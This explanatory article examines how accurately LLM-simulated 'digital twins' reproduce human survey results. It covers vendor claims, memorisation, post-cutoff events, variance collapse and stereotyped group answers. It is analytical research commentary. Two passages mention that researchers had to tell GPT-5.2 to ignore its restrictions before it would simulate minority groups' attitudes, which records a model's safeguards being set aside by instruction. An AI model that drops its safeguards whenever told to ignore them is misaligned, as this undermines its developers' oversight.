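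The polls did modestly better. There were only fourteen races, and their errors are not independent because a national swing affects all of them at once. The number of correctly predicted winners differs by only one. The figures will also change if the vote counts shift a little after 5 November. The polls' error was much larger than sampling error could explain in an average of several surveys, which supports the point that a small published margin of error does not guarantee accuracy in human polls either.

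The test favored the synthetic method. Morris, Leff and Enns call elections arguably a best case, and the forecasts relied on Pew's figures for party identification, which come from surveys of people. Without those figures, the researchers would have had to guess how many Republicans and Democrats to simulate in 2026. The study shows that a recent model, with a careful sample and help from human surveys, was less accurate than a simple average of the polls, though it doesn't show that simulation is useless for elections.

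### StatSocial's 3.3 points

Companies that sell digital twins report much better results. StatSocial says it can build twins from the observed behavior, interests and demographics of more than 150 million US adults. Its paper *The proof behind the panel* (2026) reports an average absolute error of 3.3 points over more than 40 studies. The benchmarks cover 28 topic categories and come from organizations including Pew, Gallup, Nielsen, the Census Bureau and the Federal Reserve.

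If the 3.3-point figure holds up for new questions, it's a strong result. StatSocial gives the typical error as 5 to 6 points for opt-in panels and 1 to 3 points for probability panels. A method that was more accurate than opt-in polls and returned answers the same afternoon would be useful to many companies, even if Pew had no use for it. However, StatSocial advertises "probability-panel accuracy", and 3.3 points is outside the range it gives for those panels.

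StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* also argues that its twins might do better than others because they use real behavioral data, and that accuracy depends on what each simulated respondent is grounded in rather than on AI in general. This is plausible for some questions. A record of what someone follows and buys could reveal more about their taste in running shoes than their age, race and party would. It is less clear that such a record would help with a question about zoning or a new Supreme Court decision. StatSocial mainly sells to marketers, so its twins could be good at the questions its customers ask and still fail at the ones Pew asks.

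The published evidence is too limited to judge the error rates StatSocial reports. Its sheet does not list the questions or the number of answer options, both of which affect the average. The company does not explain how it chose the 40 studies or whether others had worse results. The three error rates it compares may also come from different sets of questions, in which case the comparison with opt-in panels means little.

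### Whether the model had already read the answers

StatSocial's low error could come partly from memory, as with Pew's older questions, because all the benchmarks it names are published. Verasight's researchers raise this problem about most tests in the field, including their own earlier ones, and write that a test on past outcomes "cannot separate modelling skill from memory".

Published survey results can affect a model's answers even if it doesn't recall an exact table of them. If it was trained on many articles reporting that about 60% of Americans support a policy, it may become more likely to write a supportive answer for almost any profile. The synthetic total can then move toward the published figure even if the model has learned nothing about how opinions vary from person to person.

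Testing only on polls published after the training cutoff keeps a model from having read the exact answers in training, but many published statistics barely change from year to year. If a benchmark moved by 2 points in a year, copying last year's number would give an error of 2 points, lower than StatSocial's 3.3, without simulating anyone. A useful test would report that simple comparison next to the twins' error. Among StatSocial's sources, the problem is probably smaller for Nielsen, which sells much of its data, than for Pew and the Census Bureau, whose results are free online and so more likely to be in a model's training data.

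Election tests have the same weakness when they are run after the vote. StatSocial reports that its twins gave Trump 49.2% and Kamala Harris 49.1% in the 2024 presidential election, within 0.7 points of the actual share for each. The sheet doesn't give a date for the forecast. If the company ran it after November 2024, the result could have been in the model's training text. The twins also underestimated Trump and overestimated Harris, so they showed a near tie in a race Trump won by 1.5 points.

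Morris cites an October 2024 study by Yu and colleagues as an example of the early enthusiasm. The study had an LLM reproduce the 2020 election, and the correlation with the real state results was above 0.9. Those results had been public for almost four years, so the model may have memorized them. Correlation is also the wrong measure for a poll. If a model made every state exactly 6 points too Republican, the correlation would be 1, because the differences between states would still be correct.

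If a model remembers published survey results, that should only make its synthetic answers more accurate. Memory is therefore a reason to doubt StatSocial's low error but not Pew's finding, because Pew's twins did poorly despite any help from Pew results that Claude Opus 4.6 had read. StatSocial could easily address this doubt by publishing its twins' answers to the next few Pew or Gallup surveys before those surveys come out.

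## Which kinds of question the twins get wrong

A synthetic survey can be accurate on one question and far off on the next, even with the same simulated people and model. In June 2026, Morris and colleagues reported errors from 1.8 to 12.8 percentage points across 16 questions. If pollsters could predict which questions twins would answer accurately, they could use twins for those and survey people on the rest.

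### Events after the training cutoff

People may use an LLM for a year or more after its training cutoff, but its predictions still reflect the world as writers had described it by the cutoff. Its training data also has less about the last months before the cutoff, because people write about events for years afterward and most of that writing did not exist yet.

How much this matters depends on what the pollster asks. Suppose a Republican president orders a military operation after the cutoff. If the pollster asks the twins whether they approve, the wording of the question and the party in each profile point to a likely answer. But those clues don't help much with a question about how much the twins have heard about the operation, because the true figure depends on how widely the media covered it and what else was in the news that week.

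Opinions on a new policy proposal can be hard to predict because the parties may not have taken sides yet. GPT-4o-mini did very badly on the zoning question, which Verasight included because the model should have had little or no direct knowledge of the issue.

Opinion on older subjects also changes. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults have grown more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI in medicine would do for patients. An LLM trained mostly on earlier text about the subject could reproduce the earlier opinions, and nothing in its output would show that the figure was out of date.

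Pollsters repeat questions over the years to detect changes in public opinion. A pollster who put the same question to one model every month would get nearly the same results each time, even if public opinion had changed. Switching to a newer model could then produce a sudden jump that looked like a real shift.

### Verasight's four experiments

Smith and colleagues examined "timely and topical" questions separately from the rest of Pew's test. Verasight has published its errors question by question, so readers can see where recent events rank among other difficult subjects.

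Its June report covers four experiments, starting with the 2025 test of GPT-4o-mini. In the second, the researchers added each person's turnout history from official voter files and their opinion of Trump's tariffs. They also told the model to reason step by step and tried a newer model, GPT-5. With all this information, estimates of how people would vote in the 2026 midterms improved the most, but estimates of Trump approval got worse and those on immigration remained very inaccurate. The third experiment covered topics outside politics. In the fourth, the researchers tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could, which they called THESEUS.

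The researchers began with the records of 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. Each record included a person's age, sex, race, education, income and area. They added facts about the area, such as its median income and how it voted in 2020. The census records contain nothing about politics, so the researchers used regressions fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. THESEUS's respondents have the demographics of real people but estimated politics, unlike Pew's twins, which copy members of a panel.

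The researchers gave each profile to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and asked for the probability of every answer instead of a single choice. They then weighted the results as they would weight a normal poll, and compared them with what the 15,000 people had said. These were some of the errors:

| Question | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress (generic ballot) | 1.8 points |
| Trump approval | 2.1 points |
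| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
| Federal deportation policy | 9.2 points |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | 10.1 points |
| Federal budget | 11.0 points |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 points |

The average error across all 16 questions was 6.6 points. The two smallest errors are close to those of a real poll, since a random sample of 1,000 people misses a true figure of 50% by an average of 1.3 points by chance alone.

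But much of that accuracy came from the interviews. According to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and vote choice account for over 95% of the variation in answers to the two questions, and THESEUS took all three from Verasight's respondents. A regression fitted to the same people's data could probably have predicted Trump approval about as well without an LLM. The researchers estimate that 15,000 interviews cost $65,000 to $70,000. A company could reuse them for many questions, but it would have to pay for a lot of human polling before it saved any money.

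Morris and colleagues attribute 3.0 of the 6.6 points of error to GPT-5.4, which they get by subtracting the overall error in the estimated political traits, about 3.6 points. But errors do not usually subtract so simply. If the two sources of error were independent, their squares would add, and the LLM's part would be roughly √(6.6² − 3.6²), or 5.5 points.

The twins did worst when asked about a US military operation in Venezuela that took place after GPT-5.4 was trained. The researchers found that adding live news to the prompt did not help. One likely reason is that a news article describes the operation but doesn't give the share of Americans who have heard of it. The article might also make every twin answer like someone who has just read the news.

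Another addition did help with recent events. The researchers had the LLM look into the topic and estimate the national result directly, and then moved the twins' total halfway toward that estimate. To do this they shifted every twin by the same amount d on the scale that logistic regression uses:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + d,

where p is the twin's original probability of giving an answer and p′ is the adjusted one. Suppose half the twins have a 20% chance of having heard of an event and the other half have a 60% chance, so that the total is 40%. If the LLM's national estimate is 60%, the new total should be 50%. Setting d to 0.49 raises the two probabilities to 29% and 71%, which average 50%.

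The researchers acknowledge that this changes what the system does. The total now depends partly on one guess about the whole country. If the LLM finds published polls while researching the topic, the synthetic survey will partly repeat their results.

### Questions from other researchers

Political questions were easier for the twins. Verasight let other researchers submit the questions for its third experiment, and their topics ranged from meal-delivery apps to the state of democracy. One question asked which animals, including a velociraptor, people thought they could beat in an unarmed fight. GPT-5.2 answered for each of the 2,000 people in the survey, using a profile that included their demographics, party and 2024 vote.

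The main comparison covered 52 single-answer questions with a total of 305 answer options, and the average error was 14.5 points. That is a large error, because the average option gets only about 17% of the answers, so a program that estimated 0% for every option would have an average error of about 17 points.

The error can also be expressed in respondents. Adding up the gaps on a question and dividing by two gives the smallest share of simulated respondents who would have to change their answers to make the totals match. On the average question, this comes to

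(305 × 14.5) / (52 × 2) ≈ 43%.

The average hides big differences between questions:

| Question | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests | 2.5 points |
| Whether capitalism is working for the average American | 3.4 points |
| Interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 points |
| Responsibility for the war in Ukraine | 5.3 points |
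| Trends in customer service | 27 points |
| Whether workers who are good with AI are less likely to lose their jobs to it | 29 points |
| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 points |
| Whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones | 33 points |

Across the six subject areas, the average error was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4. The profiles explain much of the gap. One described a 39-year-old Hispanic man in Florida, a moderate Republican who had voted for Trump. Those details help predict his view of a Trump theme park, but they give little indication of whether a doctor has ever treated him badly.

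Missing information about individuals can cause a large error in the overall result, as in the earlier example of gun owners. If 30% of people in every demographic group have received inadequate medical care and the model always gives the most likely answer, the survey's estimate will be 0%.

Verasight also found a sign of the opposite problem. It compared the synthetic and human shares for all 305 options and found that a 10-point difference in the human shares went with a difference of only 8.2 points in the synthetic ones. Verasight took this to mean that the model pulls its estimates toward the middle, which seems at odds with the nearly universal answers that Pew found. But the slope of such a comparison is

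slope = correlation × (spread of the synthetic shares / spread of the human shares).

If the synthetic and human shares are equally spread out and their correlation is 0.82, the slope is also 0.82. Verasight's result can therefore occur when some estimates are too high and others too low, without a general shift toward the middle.

Results were so poor on questions that let people tick several answers that Verasight left these questions out of its averages. Of the 77 options on these questions, GPT-5.2 never chose 24. Four of those 24 had each been chosen by more than 30% of people, and one by 40%. Verasight suggests that the model picks a few obvious answers instead of considering each option. A researcher could ask about the options one by one, but that would change the survey, because people tend to say yes to more items when they have to answer each one.

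Outside researchers wrote the questions, so Verasight could not simply choose ones that would make AI look bad. The questions may still have been harder than a typical set, since people invited to test an AI system sometimes try to make it fail. GPT-5.2 needed instructions to ignore its restrictions on generating attitudes for minority groups, and it is now about a year old.

### Facts that a person may not know

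Some surveys measure what people know, such as which party has a majority in the Senate. Pew's test included factual knowledge questions, on which an LLM's own knowledge can make its twins less realistic.

A profile can make one answer to an opinion question more likely for a Republican and another for a Democrat. But the correct answer to a factual question is the same for everybody, and training favors it. Most text that mentions a well-known fact states it correctly, people seldom write about not knowing something, and AI companies train their models further to give correct answers. An instruction to answer like a particular person has to overcome this training, usually without any record of what that person knows.

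Withholding the correct answer isn't enough to get the totals right, either. The model would have to estimate how many people with a given profile know the fact, how many would admit they don't, and which wrong answers the others would choose.

Consider an invented question with four possible answers and a "not sure" option. Suppose 40% of people know the answer, 36% say they are not sure and 24% guess at random. A quarter of the guessers will be lucky, so the survey will show 46% correct, 18% wrong and 36% not sure. A researcher can remove the lucky guesses with the formula

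k = c − w / (m − 1),

where k is the share of people who know the answer, c is the share who answer correctly, w is the share who answer wrongly and m is the number of possible answers. Here k is 46 − 18/3, or 40%. If the twins instead give 90% correct answers, 5% wrong ones and 5% "not sure", the same formula gives 88%. A school board or health agency that wanted to find out what the public had not understood would conclude that there was hardly anything left to explain.

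A 2022 study by Aher and colleagues, listed in the notes *synthetic respondents*, found a problem of this kind early on. It repeated classic experiments with LLMs in place of human subjects. The models reproduced findings from economics and psychology, but they also showed a "hyper-accuracy distortion" absent from the human data. LLMs have since become far more knowledgeable, so a model that simply gave its best answer would now differ even more from the public. Newer models may also be better at playing a role, which would narrow the gap.

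A model that imitates ignorance can exaggerate it. Suppose 60% of college graduates and 40% of other adults know some fact, and 38% of adults are graduates. Then about 48% of all adults know it. If the model makes every graduate's twin answer correctly and every other twin answer incorrectly, 38% of the twins answer correctly. That total is only 10 points too low, but the model is off by 40 points for each group.

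The human answers to these questions are an imperfect standard, because people who take a survey online can look up the answers. This makes the public seem better informed than it is, so twins that answer too many correctly would look slightly more realistic than they are.

### When nobody is unsure

Simulated respondents can also say "don't know" too rarely. On zoning, none of the respondents simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose that answer. The same tendency caused little error on Trump approval, because few people were unsure.

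Yam and colleagues report that in Pew's June 2026 survey on AI in healthcare, 60% of adults were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 30% were comfortable, and around 10% gave neither answer. If the twins of that last group all took sides in the same proportions as everyone else, the uncomfortable share would rise to 60 / 90, or 67%. Yam and colleagues also found that large shares of the public were unsure about AI's impact on healthcare, and a synthetic survey could easily miss this uncertainty.

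On a closer question, leaving out the "not sure" answers can make a plurality look like a majority. If 45% of people favor a proposal, 35% oppose it and 20% are not sure, neither side has a majority, but 56% of those with an opinion are in favor. A campaign that relied on the second figure might overlook the undecided people and think it had already won.

Pollsters don't always offer "not sure" as an option, which complicates comparisons with twins. When the option is missing, Pew counts phone respondents who say they don't know as "no answer", along with people who refuse to answer or skip the question online, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). When "not sure" is offered, "no answer" includes only skips and refusals. Removing "no answer" before comparing people with twins may therefore leave out some people who had no opinion. Twins that have to choose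 from the listed options can't skip a question.

Asking the LLM for probabilities, as THESEUS does, can preserve some uncertainty. Morris and colleagues give the example of a twin with a 65% chance of approving of Trump, a 30% chance of disapproving and a 5% chance of not knowing. Averaging the probabilities of 1,000 such twins, instead of taking each one's most likely answer, leaves 5% unsure. But the probabilities have to be accurate. To match the zoning result, the model would have to give "don't know" an average probability of 29%.

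### Familiar subjects and predictable answers

According to Verasight, LLMs do well only when their training text contains information about how different groups think and those groups differ in predictable ways. The "Trump Land" question suggests that the second condition matters a lot, even when people haven't written much about the subject itself. The theme park doesn't exist and is hardly a familiar polling subject, but people's feelings about Trump strongly influence whether they want to visit it.

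Predictability does not explain all of the errors. Statehood for Washington, DC has divided the parties for years, yet THESEUS's estimate was still off by 8.8 points. Its estimates on tariffs and on pardons for the January 6 rioters also had larger errors than chance would produce in a real poll. A person's party may predict which side they would take on statehood but not whether they have thought about it.

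A July 2026 study of Taiwanese election data is a harder test of the idea that simulated answers are more accurate on familiar subjects. The answers were right 67% of the time on partisan attitudes but only 23% on sovereignty. Taiwan's relationship with China is among the most familiar subjects there, so a lack of text about it probably doesn't explain the low accuracy on sovereignty, although an LLM trained mainly on English may have seen less of the local debate.

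In the study, the LLM also came within 6 points of the accuracy of a statistical model trained on real answers. Such a small gap, despite the statistical model's advantage, suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the questions and profiles. If two voters of the same age, education and party disagree about sovereignty, neither method can predict which of them holds which view.

These percentages measure success with individuals, and a poll needs accurate totals. Suppose people divide among five positions on sovereignty in shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and their profiles contain no clue to which position they hold. If a model draws each twin's answer at random using exactly those shares, the expected proportion of individual matches is

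0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.225,

or about 23%, while the totals are correct apart from chance. An accuracy of 67% could come with much worse totals if the errors all leaned the same way.

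## Errors by party and race, and the missing disagreement

Republicans and Black adults were among the groups that Pew's twins described worst, according to Smith and colleagues. The twins also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

Sampling error explains little of this, because each group's twins are compared with the same people they copy. The only random variation left is in the twins' own answers, which in a group of 400 twins would cause an average error of about 2 points on an evenly divided question.

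A more likely explanation is that the model gives people with similar profiles answers that are too similar. This problem, which researchers call variance collapse, can produce exaggerated gaps, nearly universal answers and uneven errors at the same time.

### Disagreement within groups and between them

Variance measures how much answers differ. If a share p of people say yes to a question, the variance is p(1 − p). It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when people split evenly and falls to zero when everyone agrees. In a population made up of groups of equal size, it has two parts:

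total variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p)²,

where pᵢ is the share of group i that says yes. The first part is disagreement within the groups and the second is the difference between them. Here is an invented example with two groups:

| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Group A in favor | 60% | 95% |
| Group B in favor | 40% | 5% |
| Everyone in favor | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between the groups | 20 points | 90 points |
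| Variance within groups | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Variance between groups | 0.01 | 0.2025 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The twins are off by 35 points for each group, and they turn a mild difference of opinion into a near-total split. A client who looked only at the topline would miss these errors and think the synthetic survey was perfect.

The total variance of answers to a yes-or-no question depends only on the topline. So if the twins get the topline right but have too little variance within groups, they must have too much between groups, by the same amount.

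The same fault in the model that can exaggerate a gap between groups on one question can erase it on another where both groups lean the same way. Suppose 70% of group A and 60% of group B favor a proposal, but 95% of the twins in each group favor it. The topline rises from 65% to 95%, which makes the opinion look nearly universal, and the gap between the groups falls from 10 points to zero.

Variance collapse also causes larger errors for groups that are more divided. If Democrats split 85 to 15 on a question and Republicans split 55 to 45, and 95% of each party's twins take the party's majority side, the error is 10 points for Democrats and 40 for Republicans. This could partly explain why Pew's twins did badly on Republicans, if Republicans were more divided on many of the questions. It could also apply to Black adults. Most of them vote for Democrats, but they disagree with one another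 on many other issues, and a model that infers their opinions from their votes will miss that disagreement.

A general liberal lean in the model fits Pew's results less well on its own, though it is a more familiar explanation. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favor a liberal policy, and the twins exaggerate this gap to 75% and 25%. If the model also leans 5 points liberal, the figures become 80% and 30%. The error is then 20 points for Democrats and only 10 for Republicans, because the lean adds to the exaggeration for Democrats and partly offsets it for Republicans. For the twins to exaggerate the gap and also be less accurate for Republicans, the model has to distort Republicans' views in particular.

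Checking individual answers won't necessarily reveal the problem. If the profiles in the two-group example held no clues beyond a person's group, twins that split 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, as the people do, would match a person's answer 52% of the time. Twins that split 95 to 5 and 5 to 95 would match it 59% of the time. A company that picked its method by individual accuracy would choose the exaggerated twins over the realistic ones.

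### Narrower spreads in ChatGPT's answers

Researchers noticed the missing disagreement early. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to simulate respondents with the characteristics of real people from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters. They had the model rate social and political groups on "feeling thermometers" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

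The synthetic ratings were close on average to those of the real respondents, but they varied less, and regressions on them often gave different results from the same regressions on the human data. This matters to political scientists, who use surveys more often to find out how opinions relate to things like age, race or party than to find an average.

The two-group example shows how the averages can be right and the regression wrong. In a simple linear regression of support on group membership, the coefficient equals the gap between the groups, so it would be 0.20 for the people and 0.90 for the twins. The twins' wrong coefficient would also look more precise, because reduced disagreement within groups lowers its standard error, which measures uncertainty due to chance. With 500 respondents in each group, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the twins and 3.1 for the people.

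Bisbee and colleagues also found that small changes in wording altered the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the size of its errors is a poor guide to how current models perform. The study still shows that accurate averages can come with inaccurate relationships between variables.

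### How much politics explains

A more recent study measures the exaggeration directly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two Claude models and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data. They calculated how much of the variation in answers comes from differences between groups:

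η² = variance between groups / total variance.

η² ranges from 0%, where knowing a person's group does not help predict their answer, to 100%, where the group completely determines the answer. In the two-group example, η² is 4% for the people and 81% for the twins.

One of the American questions asked how much confidence people had in those who run banks and financial institutions. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers but up to about 67% in simulated answers. Among real respondents, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven categories of political views. Another question asked whether it is better for the man to work outside the home while the woman takes care of the family. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real answers to that question and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

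These are striking cases and not typical ones. On the American survey, the models' η² was higher than the human figure by a median of 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Some of that may be due to sample size. Even if answers have nothing to do with group membership, chance differences between k groups in a sample of n people give an average η² of

(k − 1) / (n − 1).

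With seven political categories and 100 respondents, that comes to about 6%. Chen and colleagues used about 100 simulated respondents per question but took the human figures from the full dataset, where this effect is negligible. The medians may therefore overstate the typical exaggeration, though chance can't explain a jump from 1.5% to 67%.

The international data has an equally extreme example. Respondents used a scale to rate whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for making sure everyone is provided for. The share choosing the high end of the scale differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels among real people, and by 74 points among respondents simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

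The profiles in this study contained only demographics and, for the American survey, political views and party. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to that kind of prompt. Pew used a newer model and twins of its own panel members, and also found exaggerated gaps.

### Five models and 420 software developers

Politics can also be a poor guide to opinion among people with the same job. *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?* (Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos, 2026) used a survey that asked 420 coders, designers and software developers in Silicon Valley 25 closed-ended questions about their ethics, ideology and experiences at work. As far as the researchers knew, many of the questions were new, so the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

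Some of the human results were unexpected. 80% of respondents said they routinely faced ethical issues at work, and 74% felt compelled to follow instructions that conflicted with their values. Among those who worked on products meant to support democratic ideals, 68% said the products undermined those ideals. Liberals and conservatives voiced similar concerns about the social impact of technology. People who called themselves centrists or had no political alignment were the least concerned.

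That last pattern would be hard to guess from stereotypes. A model that relies heavily on ideology would probably put liberals at one end, conservatives at the other and centrists in between.

The researchers had five AI systems generate synthetic versions of the survey: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the less well-known Incredible. The results looked plausible, but none captured the counterintuitive findings. The systems also made similar errors, so the human data was the outlier.

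This is a problem for anyone checking one model against another. If four polling firms get the same result with separate samples, their agreement is good evidence, because chance errors in one sample don't affect the others. The five AI systems learned from overlapping collections of text and could easily share misconceptions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

The human survey may have errors of its own. Even a simple random sample of 420 has a margin of error of 4.8 points. People who say yes to everything would push up several of the high percentages, and careless respondents who keep choosing the middle option might look like centrists with few concerns. Checks on response quality, or a second survey of developers, would help show whether the surprising results are real. Until then, the study is stronger evidence that the models resemble one another than that they are wrong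 on any particular question.

### Why Verasight's parties moved toward the middle

In Verasight's THESEUS experiment, the simulated respondents understated the party gap rather than exaggerating it. Morris and colleagues report that simulated Republicans did not lean far enough to the right and simulated Democrats did not lean far enough to the left, so both parties were too close to an even split. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the topline. Many of the party errors canceled out in the total.

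Yet Verasight did not find the same problem with Black voters, young people or college graduates, three groups that also lean Democratic. Errors by race and age were mostly in the high single digits. Morris and colleagues call the difference paradoxical, but the way they built the respondents probably explains it.

Pew's twins copied real people, so a Republican's twin also had that person's other recorded characteristics. THESEUS's respondents had real demographics, but a separate regression estimated each political trait. Each estimate could be reasonable for someone of that age, race and education without fitting the others. Some real Republicans voted for Kamala Harris, but assigning party and vote separately produces too many such respondents.

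In an invented example, there are equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and 90% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats voted for Trump. A model gives each Trump voter a 90% chance of approving of the president and everyone else a 20% chance. Suppose that assigning party and vote separately weakens the link between them, so that 60% of simulated Republicans and 35% of simulated Democrats are Trump voters.

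| | Traits from real people | Traits assigned separately |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who approve | 83% | 62% |
| Democrats who approve | 23.5% | 44.5% |
| Everyone who approves | 53% | 53% |

Both parties' results move toward the middle while the overall result stays the same, even though the model's predictions for Trump voters haven't changed. The weighting would not necessarily fix this. Verasight matched the totals for each political trait and for the combination of race and party, but the sample could still have the wrong combinations of party and vote.

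This would also explain why Black voters did not have the same problem. Race came directly from the census record, and the regressions used it to predict both party and vote, so it stayed correlated with both. Verasight could test the explanation by counting the simulated Republicans assigned a Harris vote, or by running the same prompt with the traits its survey respondents reported.

The answer format may have contributed. THESEUS averaged probabilities, which preserves disagreement. Recording only each respondent's most likely answer would hide it. The same model can therefore make a party look too divided with the first method and too united with the second.

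The THESEUS prompt also told the model to expect a lot of uncertainty. For policy questions that few people think about, it suggested a "don't know" share of 18% to 35%. Suppose Republicans really oppose a policy by 80% to 10%, with 10% unsure. If 30% of their twins are unsure and the rest split in the same 8-to-1 ratio, opposition falls to 62% and the party looks less one-sided than it is.

The optional adjustment toward a national estimate is a less convincing explanation. It moves every respondent's probability in the same direction, so it cannot shift Republicans to the left and Democrats to the right on the same question.

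Adding live news to the prompt did reduce the differences between groups in a different way. The model treated the information about national opinion as instructions for every respondent, so their answers converged.

### Gaps that shrink on one subject and grow on another

Like Verasight, *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models made groups look more alike than they were. The study varied whose profile a model received, where the profile came from and how many facts it contained. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups. Traits that didn't fit together may explain Verasight's results for the parties, but they are unlikely to explain every case where the gaps between groups were too small.

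Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading LLMs with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on subjects including health, crime, education and values. The models understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, depending on the subject, and rarely identified correctly which groups differed most.

The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than simply giving every group the survey's average answer. This is a low bar, because the average contains no information about groups. Suppose the model gets the topline right, and a group's true figure is d points from the average. Using the average for that group gives an error of d. If the model multiplies the difference by c, its error is

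|c − 1| × d,

which is larger than d only if c is above 2 or below 0. The model has to more than double the real difference or get its direction wrong. In the example with splits of 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, using the average would be off by 10 points for each group, while the twins are off by 35. In practice the model may also get the topline wrong, which makes it easier to lose to the average.

Variance collapse could explain some but not all of the mixed results. *Necessary for What?* found that models kept differences in circumstances, whereas Ratto found that they erased differences in access to services and other lived experience, possibly because some circumstances are easier to infer from the profile than others. Income, for example, is a good clue to whether someone owns a home but not to whether a local clinic turned them away.

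A pollster therefore can't correct the results by shrinking every gap by the same proportion. Halving every gap, for example, would correct the ones the twins doubled, but it would increase the error where a gap is already too small and leave the wrong group ahead where the model has reversed the gap. The pollster would need human answers to find out which correction each question needs.

### Possible causes

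Chen and colleagues suggest that LLMs give the stereotyped answer of a typical person with the profile's characteristics. Several findings support this. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed demographic details in the profiles, and the models' answers changed in response to every demographic field they received. Some of these changes had no counterpart in the human data. If a twin's view of highway speed limits changes when the only edit to its profile is from Methodist to Lutheran, the model is probably treating an irrelevant detail as a clue.

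In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers from US participants in the World Values Survey, with and without a description of the person. The descriptions did not clearly improve the overall match with the human answers, and often made it significantly worse. Answers to most questions changed very little, but the distortions were especially large for a few questions and some underrepresented groups. Where the models did worse with a description than without one, the description itself must have contributed to the error.

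The stereotypes may come from the training text. News stories and political commentary often describe a group by what sets it apart, and an article headlined "Republicans oppose the plan" may not mention the 40% who support it. Some people also wrote more of the text than others. Ratto found that models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This would be expected if these groups wrote less of the text or if others wrote about them carelessly.

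But this evidence is indirect. Models could also do worse on disadvantaged groups because those groups' opinions are harder to predict from a short profile. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to train otherwise identical models on different text, or at least compare how often the training text describes each group with the errors for that group.

Synthetic surveys could make the text that models train on less reliable over time. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that if people publish synthetic answers as human data, later models may learn from them. Researchers who used the same data as their human benchmark would struggle to detect the error.

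Safety training is another possible cause. AI companies train their models to avoid prejudiced or offensive statements, which could make them less likely to give some people's real opinions. Verasight had to instruct GPT-5.2 to ignore its restrictions before it would simulate the attitudes of minority groups, so the training affects some synthetic surveys.

It is much less clear that safety training causes the errors Pew found. A model trained to avoid stereotypes should make groups look more alike, which fits the flattening in *Necessary for What?* better than Pew's exaggerated gaps. Safety training might still explain part of the error for Republicans if it discourages opinions more common among them. Researchers could test this on open models, whose developers often release versions from before and after this training. They would give both versions the same profiles and compare the errors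 for each group.

The best-supported cause of missing disagreement is that many prompts ask for a single answer. If a model always returns the most likely one, its answers leave out the disagreement it would otherwise predict.

Chen and colleagues tested this by also asking for the probability of every answer. They compared the overall human and synthetic results using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and at most 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the probabilities reduced the divergence from 0.082 to 0.017 on the American survey and from 0.274 to 0.037 on the international one. This made the spread of opinion in the population as a whole much more realistic.

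Asking for probabilities did not fix the differences between groups. Sonnet's η² on the American survey exceeded the human figure by a median of 8 points with single answers and 10 points with probabilities. So asking for one answer seems to explain much of the missing disagreement in the totals, while the exaggerated effect of demographics comes at least partly from what the model has learned.

### Studying the minority within a group

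These errors matter most to anyone studying people who disagree with their own group. Suppose an organization wants to find Republicans who support a policy that most Republicans oppose. A survey of 1,000 Republicans who split 60 to 40 against the policy would find 400 supporters, but if their digital twins split 95 to 5, the twins would show only 50. The organization might decide there are too few supporters to be worth contacting.

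The organization could generate 8,000 twins to get 400 supporters, but they would probably be the wrong ones. A model that relies too much on profiles will choose the Republicans whose profiles look least Republican, such as moderates in cities. If the real supporters are spread evenly between cities and small towns, the synthetic survey will show a difference that doesn't exist. The organization would then spend its money in the cities and overlook supporters elsewhere.

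A similar problem arises with people who belong to two groups with different political reputations, such as Black Republicans. Their race may push the model toward one answer and their party toward another, and the result may not match what they think. Pollsters can oversample a small group to measure its views more precisely, but adding twins only produces more answers from the same model.

Companies often use surveys to decide which customers to focus on, and Chen and colleagues tested how well synthetic respondents would serve that purpose. For each question and demographic trait, they identified the group that was highest on the answer scale. The highest group in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed from the highest group in the human data in 50% of cases on the American survey and 72% on the international one. The gap between the highest and lowest groups in the synthetic answers was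 typically more than twice the real gap.

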